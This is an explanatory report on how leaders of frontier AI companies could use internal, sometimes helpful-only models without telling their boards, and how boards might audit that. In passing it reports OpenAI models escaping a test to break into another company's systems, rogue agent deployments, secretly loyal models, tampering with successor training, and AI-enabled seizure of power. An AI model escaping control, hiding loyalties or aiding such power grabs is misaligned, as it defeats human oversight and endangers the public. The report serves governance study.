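# Undisclosed Use of Frontier AI Models by Company Leaders, and How It Could Be Audited

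## How frontier models are used inside the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each can use its newest model before anyone outside has access. Some of these models are never released to the public. Executives decide which employees may use a new model and for what, and they may face fewer restrictions on it than anyone else in the company. The board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her, is responsible for supervising these executives.

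Executives could in principle use a frontier model, or order staff to use one for them, without telling the board, which then could not supervise that use. No case of an executive secretly using such a model for private ends has become public. How easily it could happen depends on who has access to the company's internal models and who reports to whom.

### From training to release

A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by first training the model to predict text from a vast collection of writing, then training it further to follow instructions, solve problems, and usually also refuse harmful requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model at any of these stages, so a company tends to start using its own model well before launch.

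Companies can have a frontier model long before the public does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of internal use from the safety group Apollo Research, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for six months before releasing it. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview internally and with a very small outside group, then limited its launch in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The company had never formally planned to make that version generally available. Its staff were meanwhile using the model heavily, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

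Even after a model launches, the public may have access to fewer of its capabilities than the company does. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

This difference exists partly because testing takes time, so the newest model is nearly always internal. Safeguards also often reduce capability, and a company has less incentive to accept that loss for its own engineers than for millions of customers who could embarrass it. There are strategic reasons too. Stix and colleagues argue that a model able to do the work of AI researchers could eventually be worth more to its developer than the revenue from selling access, and that holding it back would also deny it to competitors.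 If they are right, the gap between what insiders and outsiders can use should widen as models get better at AI research.

### Internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". They describe three features of it: differences between the internal system and the released one, privileged access, and privileged application.

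Internal models differ from released ones in their testing and safeguards. Outside testers and a varied public probe a released model, whereas a company may discover what an internal one can do mainly by using it. An internal model may also have far more access. It might read the company's code and confidential research, run experiments on its computing clusters, or even have permission to change the training of its successors. An employee who can rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, could tell the model always to act in that employee's interest. Stix and colleagues cite a loosely related example, the chatbot Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose system prompt at one point included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction in that public product, but outsiders have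 no such chance with an internal model.

Much of this was conjecture in April 2025, as Stix and colleagues admitted, because companies disclosed so little. Anthropic has since described part of it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, which refers to "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". The policy also recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, companies have controls on misuse by staff "up to and including the company's CEO". This is one of its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

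Privileged access means that an internal group can use a system before its external release. The group might be the whole company, a few teams, or only the leadership. Stix and colleagues distinguish several versions of leadership-only access. A company could show a new model to the chief executive, the other top executives and the board before telling staff, or it could leave the board out. In the most restrictive version, only the chief executive has access. Stix and colleagues present these as possibilities, not as reported practice, but say that a leadership-only model protected by strong confidentiality agreements would have little or no meaningful oversight. Restricting a dangerous model to a few people reduces the number who could misuse it, but it also reduces the number who could notice misuse.

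Privileged application is what the people with access then do with the model. In the lightest use, an employee asks it questions or has it speed up a task. In heavier use, staff give it parts of a project and act on the results. In the heaviest use, it works as a virtual colleague or replaces whole teams, and makes decisions on its own. Executives already use AI in the lightest way. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that his new workflow was "I think with AI and work with my colleagues". Nothing about that is improper, and most of what executives do with internal models will be much like it.

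### Helpful-only models

Developers usually train public models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only model is a version trained to comply with any request, and companies do not offer it to the public.

Researchers keep helpful-only models because refusals get in the way of measurement. If a tester asks a model to help break into a power company's network and it declines, the tester learns almost nothing about whether it could have helped. That ability still matters because an attacker might trick the public version into complying, or steal the weights and train the refusals away. Safety evaluations therefore often use helpful-only variants, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explained in July 2026. OpenAI was running versions without guardrails in the test from which its models escaped that month to break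 into another company's systems.

The same property makes these versions attractive to a dishonest insider. Stix and colleagues point out that if a company builds its internal tools on a helpful-only model, anyone using those tools gets capabilities that no customer has. A normal model might refuse to help an executive spy on a colleague. A determined user can often persuade it to comply, but a helpful-only model lacks even this weak safeguard.

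### How large the gap was in 2026

The best-measured example is an unreleased model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that staff were using the model "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out largely on its own), and that it had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

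Model 2's lead over Anthropic's other models depends on the measure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a long commentary on the company's disclosures, puts the lead at only 1.5 points on a general capability index, or about one month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, then the company's top named model. Zvi suspects that the index understates the lead, because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal jobs and had little reason to develop its general skills. That seems plausible, and it would mean that an outsider watching general benchmarks could miss a large lead in the work the company cares about.

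By late autumn the reported gap between internal and public models had grown. On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, described unreleased models that Business Today called "far more capable" than the public ones. Daily Sabah reported that some of these insiders were debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies for good, and that others wanted training to stop. Some feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety, although IBTimes UK (2026) noted that the Axios article named none of these employees. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

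Anonymous employees' impressions don't measure a model's capability, and people who are worried about a technology may overrate it. But Axios also reported concrete examples. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for over a century one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, made with an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems, according to Daily Sabah. Such results suggest that the internal models are very strong. They are weaker evidence of how far those models are ahead of public ones, since a public model given the same effort might have managed some of the proofs.

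Internal use has also grown well beyond a few researchers trying out a prototype. In 2024 Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, which Stix and colleagues still treated as an early sign. Transformer reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used for writing AI code internally a hundredfold within six months. This volume makes oversight harder, because a few private conversations between an executive and a model would not stand out among so much legitimate use.

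### Who supervises whom

In an ordinary company, staff answer to executives, executives to the chief executive, and the chief executive to a board of directors elected by shareholders. The board may assign particular subjects, such as safety at an AI company, to a committee of its members. Directors mostly have other jobs, meet from time to time, and learn about the company largely from the executives they supervise. Staff see much more day to day but have no authority over the company's leaders.

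OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed this arrangement. Each is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Both companies have therefore put another body above the board.

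A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. After the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. In practice, the two boards have nearly the same members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman.

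The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a non-voting observer on the operating company's board. The Foundation made Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, a non-voting observer too. Their observer status gives the committee some distance from the business, and the committee also has real power. Kolter testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, acknowledges this but found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff to support its part-time members.

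Those delays all concerned releases, and a model that OpenAI uses only internally may never be considered for release. The committee's remit covers development and deployment generally, and OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, applies to internal models. But OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain complains, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee would ever review an executive's own use of an internal model.

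Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the company's prospectus, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and public investors have the other 49.9%. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's shares were trading by 24 November 2026.

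Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chair of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, she also sits on the committee that nominates directors, which is allowed because stock exchange rules don't require companies with a controlling holder to keep that committee independent. The board's outsiders include Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who is lead independent director. Two others, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the safety and risk committee.

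The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to work through the directors it elects, and replace them if they would not act. The trustees would first have to learn of a problem, either from someone else or through an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, which they can request. They did not request one for the August 2026 report that disclosed Model 2, according to Zvi.

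## What counts as undisclosed use by leadership

Use of a frontier model by senior executives, or on their orders, counts as undisclosed when nobody has told the board about it and the board would need to know about it to do its job. The second condition keeps the term from covering every email that a chief executive polishes with an unreleased model. Applying it takes judgement, and two sensible directors may disagree about a particular use. They should consider who is using the model, which version they have, what they are using it for and what the board already knows.

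### Who, which version and for what purpose

In this definition, senior executives are the chief executive and any other officer who can overrule the staff in charge of the company's controls. Companies already try to guard against dishonest insiders, whom *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes as "employees or contractors" who misuse, steal or tamper with internal models. A chief executive is an employee too, but the people who run the usual defences, such as vetting, access limits and monitoring, answer to the chief executive, so those defences may fail against him or her. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, therefore recommends security that is "robust against senior executives".

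Use by leadership includes delegated use, such as when a chief executive has an engineer put questions to a model or gives an AI agent a task and leaves it running for a week. An engineer who secretly uses a model for his or her own ends is an ordinary insider threat and falls outside the definition.

The version matters because one name can cover quite different systems, so a board told only that the chief executive "uses Claude" learns very little about what is being used. Delaney and colleagues define internal use to include both unreleased models and public ones with "enhanced capabilities, expanded access, or reduced safety filters". Stix and colleagues add that some companies seem to let staff retrain models into their own variants, which are hard to track.

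Delaney and colleagues designed a test for deciding which systems companies should report to regulators. A system qualifies if it is riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. Directors could use the same test to decide which versions to ask about.

The purpose of a leader's AI use can range from ordinary company work to private gain. As an example of ordinary work, Claire Zillman's *The message Mark Zuckerberg is sending with his AI sidekick* (Fortune, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Meta's chief executive was building an AI agent to help him do his job, and that it was getting him information he would otherwise have had to ask several people for. No board needs a report on each question he asks it. Between the extremes is work for the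 company on matters that the directors should decide, such as a merger, or that concern the directors themselves, such as how to win a vote against them.

Some purposes should concern the board even if the leader uses AI very little. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal paper, concludes that directors must not allow the use of AI tools for unethical or unlawful ends such as surveillance, which is hard to do if they don't know about the use. Purpose is also the hardest thing to establish. A request to analyse a small drug company's finances reads the same whether the executive is planning an acquisition for the company or buying shares for a personal portfolio.

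### Five levels of board knowledge

"The board knew" can refer to five levels of knowledge: that a model exists, what it can do, who has access to it, how those people use it, and what has resulted. The table follows one invented example through all five.

| Level | What the directors know | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | The company has a model stronger than its public ones | Whether it is dangerous |
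| 2. Capability | The model can find secrets in vast amounts of financial data | Who could use it for that |
| 3. Access | Forty engineers and two executives can use it | Whether the executives do |
| 4. Use | One executive has it study possible takeover targets every week | Whether anyone acts on the answers |
| 5. Results | The executive has bought shares in one of the targets | Results that nobody recorded |

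Directors may learn these things out of order, for example by reading about a result in a newspaper before anyone tells them that the model exists. They can also mistake knowing about one level for knowing about all of them. Anthropic's disclosures about its unreleased Model 2, for instance, included test scores and the staff's heavy use of it for coding. A director who had read them would still not know whether any executive was using the model for something else.

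People outside the company are worse off than its directors, who lack much of the same information but can at least demand answers. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that governments and the public cannot reliably determine which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do, how staff use them, or whether staff follow the company's own safety rules.

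No board could read every conversation, and trying would waste directors' time. For any model riskier than the public ones, directors can reasonably expect to know the first three levels in full. For use and results, they need only a general account, plus anything unusual. A board can therefore approve ordinary use in advance, perhaps through a policy that executives may use unreleased models for company work on the same logged systems as everyone else. A chief executive could then draft a speech with one without further disclosure, but would have to disclose using one to investigate a director, because the directors who voted for the policy would not have thought it covered that.

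### Practices that look similar

A company can keep a model secret from the public with its board's knowledge and approval. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, according to Delaney and colleagues, and announced the model on 7 April. That six-week gap does not imply that Anthropic's directors were unaware of the model.

"Shadow AI", which means employees using AI tools without management's knowledge or oversight, is almost the reverse of undisclosed use by leadership. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why boards should be nervous about the rise of "shadow AI"* gives the example of Samsung, whose semiconductor engineers put confidential material into ChatGPT three times within 20 days in 2023, including source code and a transcript of an internal meeting. Samsung had allowed them to use ChatGPT, and the problem was the material they entered. The main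 worry with shadow AI is that company secrets will leak through another company's product. An executive using the company's own model leaks nothing, and may have every permission the company's systems can grant.

Undisclosed use and skipped safety reviews are separate problems, since executives can secretly use a model that has passed every review, or skip a review and tell the board. Late testing is not in itself concealment. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), a survey of AI companies, OpenAI disclosed that outside safety tests had come after broad internal deployment. The two problems overlap when leaders skip a review and hide that from the board.

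An executive's undisclosed use of agents differs from a "rogue deployment" because at least one human knows about it. The term comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines one as a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". In practice, an engineer who found unexplained agents on the company's computers might not be able to tell whether they had escaped control or were working for an executive.

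A secret loyalty differs from undisclosed use because it is trained into the model itself. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) uses the term for a model that secretly works for a particular person or group but otherwise seems to behave as it should. A helpful-only model has no such loyalty. It will help whoever has access, whether that is the chief executive spying on a director or the director spying on the chief executive. *Secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the threat, therefore excludes models that just become helpful-only when someone enters a password. It also excludes models whose loyalty is open. Undisclosed use could lead to a secret loyalty, because an executive with private access to a strong model might use it to tamper with the training of the next one. Auditors would look for undisclosed use in the records of who used a model, and for a secret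 loyalty in the model and its training data.

### Hard cases

A chief executive who drafts emails with a pre-release model falls outside the definition, as long as the directors know that executives get early access. Sam Altman described something similar on a podcast in July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. NDTV's *I Feel Useless* reports that he had given the model a difficult email question, and Business Today's *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions* (2025) quotes him as saying "it answered it perfectly". He was hardly hiding this, since he told a large audience. If a chief executive is secretly negotiating to sell the company by email, the board still needs to know about the negotiation, but it makes little difference what software drafted the messages.

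The verdict changes if the same chief executive uses a helpful-only model with logging switched off, because the board needs to know about that whatever its purpose. Either choice can have an innocent explanation, but a safety tester who needs a model that doesn't refuse can apply for access, and a company can keep technical staff from reading about a merger or a lawsuit by limiting who may read the log. Safeguards a company might require, according to the Future of Life Institute's survey, include time-limited access to helpful-only models for staff with a legitimate research need, and keeping logs for at least 30 days. The essay *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* treats logging all internal use of frontier models as the minimum. In a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a chief executive who gradually takes over the world starts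 with an unlogged helpful-only model.

None of this would prove misuse. An honest executive has a reason to leave the log on, because it could provide evidence that clears him or her. If the company logs nobody's conversations, the missing log is not evidence of bad intent, but the directors should still know about so large a gap.

If the chair knows about the use but the other directors do not, it is still undisclosed, because the board makes its decisions as a group. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a close parallel, in which the chair of a board's technology committee learns from an audit that an AI system has problems, keeps quiet, and lets the board approve a wider roll-out on incomplete information. Many chief executives, including Altman, also sit on their own boards, so if one director's knowledge were enough, they could meet the requirement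 by telling no one. An exception is reasonable where the board has delegated the subject to a committee, or has agreed that the chair may withhold something for a time, such as during an investigation of another director. The directors then know that there are things they have not been told, and have chosen who should be told.

A founder who controls the board still has to tell it about their use of AI models. Control lets the founder replace directors who object, but it does not give the directors the facts, and other shareholders may be relying on those directors. If the board would have approved the use anyway, the founder would have lost little by telling it. Control can make disclosure less useful, however. If the directors know everything but are too dependent on the founder to act, the use is no longer undisclosed, and the company has a different problem that better reporting will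 not fix. The definition does not cover a founder who owns the whole company and is its only director, because there is no separate board to inform. Any objection to secret use in that case has to rest on the public interest.

The hardest of these cases may be the board that never asked. If the directors had never heard of a model, its use is still undisclosed, because they could not have asked who was using it. Executives therefore have to volunteer at least the first three levels. If they do and the directors ask nothing further, an executive who would have answered honestly has concealed nothing, and much of the blame moves to the board. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tentatively suggests that a board's unwillingness to seek advice on how AI could transform its business might be bad enough to breach its duty to the company. The suggestion concerns companies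 in general, and it seems stronger for a company whose whole business is AI.

The board nearly always needs to know when an executive's other company uses the AI company's models, because the executive stands to gain while the AI company bears the costs and the risk. The nearest public example is an open collaboration between OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a biotech start-up in which Altman had invested $180 million, as The Decoder noted. *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes the results of their work on GPT-4b micro, a small model specialised for protein engineering that was not available to the public. Both companies publicised the project, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's board was unaware of it.

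Altman's investments have also caused disputes. When OpenAI's board briefly fired him in 2023, its members were worried about how little they knew about those investments, according to Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*. In 2026, six Republican attorneys general accused him of "a history of self-dealing", while OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his outside involvements, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*. These disputes are about money, and nobody in them accused Altman of secretly using a model. But they show why disclosing an investment would not be enough, since a board could know that its chief executive owns part of a drug company without knowing that the company has a model its rivals cannot get.

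### When undisclosed use is material

A use is material if a competent director who learned of it would want to act, for example by demanding an explanation, attaching a condition or stopping it. Many uses that boards never hear about are not material, and there is nothing wrong with them.

An executive's personal interest in the outcome is the clearest sign that a use is material. Another sign is that the executive has weakened the safeguards or the records. Use directed at the board, or at people who might report to it, is also material because it affects the directors' ability to supervise anything else. So is use whose effects are hard to undo, such as a change to how the company trains its next model.

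The model's strength matters mainly in comparison with what is publicly available. Delaney and colleagues argue that companies should judge the risk of an internal model against what people can already do with public AI systems and other tools. Directors can likewise ask what the executive gained by using this model instead of one anybody can buy. They can drop the matter if the gain was a slightly better speech, but if it was the ability to break into a rival's network, they should have known that the executive had access before anyone used it.

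Unreported use of a model, even when material, is misconduct only if it involves something more, such as breaking an existing rule, taking a private benefit without approval, or misleading the directors. An executive who lies when a director asks about the model commits misconduct, even if they used it only to draft emails. New models arrive quickly, however, and an executive may have had early access for months before anyone thought to write a rule about reporting it. The remedy in that case is to write the rule and tell the board about the use.

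## The argument that private AI advice weakens a board

Some uses of AI should worry a board because of what the executive does with it, such as spying on a director. But a chief executive who only asks an AI for business advice might weaken the board too, by having less reason to talk to it. The argument has four steps:

1. Directors depend on executives for most of what they know about the company.
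2. Executives share some of this information because they want the directors' advice.
3. A capable AI can advise an executive without anyone else knowing.
4. An executive with such an AI will therefore share less, and directors who know less will supervise less well.

The argument's first step, that directors depend on management for information, is hardly disputed. Larcker, Seru and colleagues explain in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (2025) that directors are allowed to rely on what management tells them unless they see warning signs. The paper also cites a Deloitte study from about 2004 that found a gap between the information directors considered important to their company's performance and the information they received.

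The second step covers only part of what executives share. They also report to the board because the law requires it and because they need its approval for large decisions such as mergers. When they want advice, they tend to share earlier and less formal material, such as a half-formed plan or a problem they can't solve. Directors can learn a lot from this, and at that stage they can still change the decision.

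Executives have always been able to get private advice from a banker, a consultant or a friend. Ferreira and Li (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* that AI is different because consulting it is both private and nearly free. A consultant, by contrast, sends an invoice and might mention the conversation to someone.

### How an executive decides whether to ask the board

The economists Daniel Ferreira and Jin Li turned the argument into a mathematical model of an ordinary company. In it, a chief executive finds a business problem, such as a possible acquisition, and has to assess it. The problem's difficulty and the executive's knowledge are each a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The executive gets the assessment right if their knowledge is at least as great as the difficulty, which happens half the time. Nobody can see either number, but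 the executive can check whether the finished assessment is wrong.

An executive whose assessment is wrong can stick with it, ask an AI or ask the board. The directors can solve any problem, but helping distracts them from their other work, which makes their help less valuable. In Ferreira and Li's illustrative example, their help is worth the same as a 60% chance of success.

Asking the board for help is risky because only executives who have failed need to ask, so the directors can infer that the executive is probably less able than a replacement would be. A tough board then dismisses the executive, while a friendly one does not. Shareholders cannot choose the outcome directly, but they can choose how independent the board is, which sets the chance that it will be tough. If that chance is too high, executives hide their failures and the board cannot help, but if it is too low, bad executives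 keep their jobs. The best board for shareholders is therefore often partly friendly.

Let w be the executive's bonus for success, B the value to the executive of keeping the job, h the chance that the board's help succeeds, and t the chance that the board is tough. An executive who has failed and asks for help can expect hw + (1 − t)B. One who says nothing gets no bonus but keeps the job, which is worth B. The executive will therefore ask only if t is no greater than hw/B.

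If an AI can solve a share k of the problems that the executive failed to solve, saying nothing is worth kw + B, because the executive may earn the bonus and certainly keeps the job. The limit on t falls to (h − k)w/B, so the better the AI, the friendlier the board has to be before the executive will talk to the directors.

The directors know how capable the AI is, but they cannot see whether the executive has used it. In the main version of the model, the executive never uses it to replace the board's advice, because shareholders make the board friendly enough that the executive keeps asking it for advice. The harm comes from the AI's "availability, not its use", as Ferreira and Li put it. With a friendlier board, bad executives keep their jobs more often, which costs the company money. The executive is no better off, because the company can pay less for a safer job.

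This result depends on a limit to severance pay. For the case without AI, Ferreira and Li show that a company without this limit could compensate failed executives for losing their jobs and still have a fully tough board, as long as replacing them was worth more to the company than the job was to them. They assume a limit partly because US tax law heavily penalises severance above about three times base salary.

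### A worked example

Suppose an AI can solve every problem with a difficulty of up to 0.8. It solves 80% of all problems but only 64% (0.8 squared) of those the executive fails to solve, because these tend to be harder. Out of 100 problems, the executive fails on 50 and the AI solves 32 of these, so the number that need the directors' help falls from 50 to 18.

However, the directors would hear about only those 18 problems if the executive had time to check the AI's answer and then go to the board when that answer was wrong. Ferreira and Li analyse this case in an appendix. In their main version, the executive has no time for a second check and must choose between the AI and the board. Shareholders then make the board friendlier, and all 50 problems still reach the directors, but they are less likely to act on them.

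The main version also fails if the AI is too good. If the board's help gives a 60% chance of success and the AI's help gives 64%, the executive never asks the board, however friendly it is. If the board's help gives 70%, the executive can still just barely be persuaded to ask, but the chance that the board is tough falls from 58% to 3%, with Ferreira and Li's other numbers unchanged.

A weaker AI makes the two versions easier to compare. The table uses numbers from Ferreira and Li's illustrations, in which the AI solves 20% of the problems the executive fails to solve. These numbers are not estimates for real boards.

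| Situation | Problems that reach the board | Chance that the board is tough | Chance that an executive who fails unaided keeps the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| AI or board, but not both | 50% | 28% | 72% |
| AI first, then board if needed | 40% | 42% | 67% |

Failing executives are safer with AI in both versions. When they can consult the AI first, they are safer partly because the board is friendlier and partly because the AI's help hides their failures. The directors cannot tell an executive whom the AI has rescued from one who needed no help.

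### When AI makes the executive better

So far the AI has solved problems alone, like a colleague. Ferreira and Li also consider AI as a tool that extends the executive's own knowledge. If it extends that knowledge by half, the executive fails on a third of problems instead of half.

The board still becomes friendlier, for a less obvious reason. Success is now easier, so the company can get the executive to work for a smaller bonus. But a smaller bonus gives a failed executive less to gain from the board's help, so the board has to become less threatening. In this case the company's profits rise overall, because the executive's better work is worth more than the lost supervision, whereas an AI that only replaces the board's advice lowers profits.

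Real AI does both, so the model doesn't determine whether a particular company gains or loses. It also doesn't imply that boards should keep executives away from AI. *AI in the Boardroom*, a plain-language summary Ferreira wrote for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), says that companies should adjust their governance instead of resisting the technology.

The results are more complicated if AI can also find the business opportunities. At first, the company has to pay executives a higher bonus to stop them leaving the search to the AI, and the higher bonus allows a tougher board. Once the AI is good enough at searching, the company stops paying for the executives' effort, and both the bonus and the board's toughness fall to their minimum.

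### When directors use AI too

The obvious objection is that directors can use AI as well. Larcker and colleagues expect AI to narrow the gap between what directors and managers know, because directors could search the company's data instead of waiting for management's slides. The working paper *AI and Corporate Governance*, from the business school INSEAD, goes further and argues that AI could finally let boards provide the informed, independent oversight they are supposed to.

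Ferreira and Li agree that AI could help if directors gain more from it than the executive does. If AI makes directors better advisers, executives have more reason to consult them, and shareholders can choose a tougher board. But if the board's chance of solving a problem and the AI's own chance rise by the same amount, the bonus still falls, so the board still ends up friendlier than before. Ferreira doubts that directors will gain more, because chief executives use AI daily while most independent directors work part-time.

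In the model, AI that helps directors discover problems for themselves makes no difference, because shareholders have already made the board friendly enough for the executive to report every problem. In a real company where executives hide problems, it could matter a great deal, and Larcker and colleagues' optimism is more convincing there.

Directors can search only the data they have access to. Larcker and colleagues note that boards may not want unlimited access, partly because a director who finds a warning sign has to investigate it. They also describe how an executive could confidentially ask an AI to find the weaknesses in a proposal before presenting it. The executive might then improve the proposal, or might only prepare better answers to the directors' questions about a bad one. The directors could not easily tell which without seeing the conversation.

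### How much executives use AI

Ferreira and Li offer no data of their own on whether executives with AI tell their boards less, but they cite a large survey to show that executives are using it. The survey, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical working week, 28% did not use AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours, and 7% for longer. The average was 1.5 hours. In the United States and Britain, the two countries where the paper compares job titles, chief executives used AI more than other senior executives.

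Use is rising quickly. In Britain, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year. Ferreira and Li describe this as an increase of more than 50% in 2025 in a large international survey, but the figure covers only the survey's British part. By summer 2026, the average was 2.1 hours across a somewhat larger group of countries.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025* suggests heavier use. Of more than 800 senior leaders at large American companies, 82% used AI every week and 46% every day. The two surveys may be compatible, because larger companies adopt AI more, and someone who uses it for ten minutes every working day would still fall into Yotzov and colleagues' "up to 1 hour" group.

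Even an hour or two a week might replace an occasional call to a director, but neither survey shows whether it does. Testing this would be difficult because AI tends to spread through a whole company at once, so a change in how the board works might have nothing to do with the chief executive's own use. Ferreira and Li say that a fair test would need to isolate that use, which would be especially hard at an AI company.

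An experiment on ordinary people gives this argument some indirect support. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 participants hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. All participants could decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

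In the first study, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with access to it. The effect persisted in a later study where participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with rates of 41% and 8%. In another study, without money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

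Answering film trivia is very different from running a company, and the participants had no board to consult. The AI's answers were also wrong by design, so the experiments don't show that AI usually makes people less accurate. But they point to a problem that Ferreira and Li's model leaves out. The executive in their model checks the work, knows that it is wrong and decides whether to admit it. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants often did not seem to realise that they should doubt the answer. An executive who didn't realise this would fail to consult the board without trying to hide anything, so making the board friendlier would not help.

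### Applying the argument to AI companies

In the model, everyone knows what the AI can do, as with a public chatbot, so shareholders know to choose a friendlier board. But an executive at an AI company may have a much stronger AI that the directors have never heard of.

Ferreira and Li do not analyse that case, but their reasoning suggests it would be worse. Shareholders make the board as tough as they can without deterring the executive from asking for help, so the executive is only just willing to ask. An AI even slightly better than shareholders expected would then stop the executive from asking. In the model, an executive who doesn't ask for help looks competent, so a board that did not know about the AI would mistake its work for the executive's ability.

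An unreleased model is also the most likely to become a better adviser than the board, and friendliness stops working once that happens. It is unclear whether any model has reached that point in business strategy. An AI that can prove theorems isn't necessarily a good judge of a merger, and experienced directors may know things about people and politics that nobody has written down.

Other features of AI companies make the argument weaker. A founder whom the board cannot realistically dismiss has little to fear from asking it for help, so private AI advice would change the founder's reliance on the board less until that advice was better than the board's. These boards also learn much of what they most need to know, such as whether a new model is dangerous, from safety staff, test results and formal reports rather than from requests for advice. An executive's private use of AI does not directly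 reduce the information they get from those sources.

Ferreira and Li note that executives would be more willing to share information if contracts penalised them for withholding it and the withholding could be verified. They set this aside because nobody can specify in advance every strategic problem that an executive ought to report. A contract could more easily require executives to use the company's frontier models only on logged systems, since the company controls the computers that run them. Directors might at least learn from the log that an executive had sought advice on a merger months before telling the board. But if directors read such conversations routinely, an executive might take the sensitive questions to another company's public model, where the board would have no log to read.

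## The argument from exclusive access to power

A chief executive who stops asking the board for advice is harder to supervise, but the board can still dismiss him or her. "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the leaders of an AI company could go much further and use its models to seize control of a country.

Seizing power has always required the help of many people, and advanced AI could do their work instead. If only a few leaders could use that AI, and nobody else found out in time to stop them, a small group or even one person could take power unlawfully.

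The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that such systems were far more advanced than anything that existed, but that many researchers thought they could plausibly exist within five or ten years.

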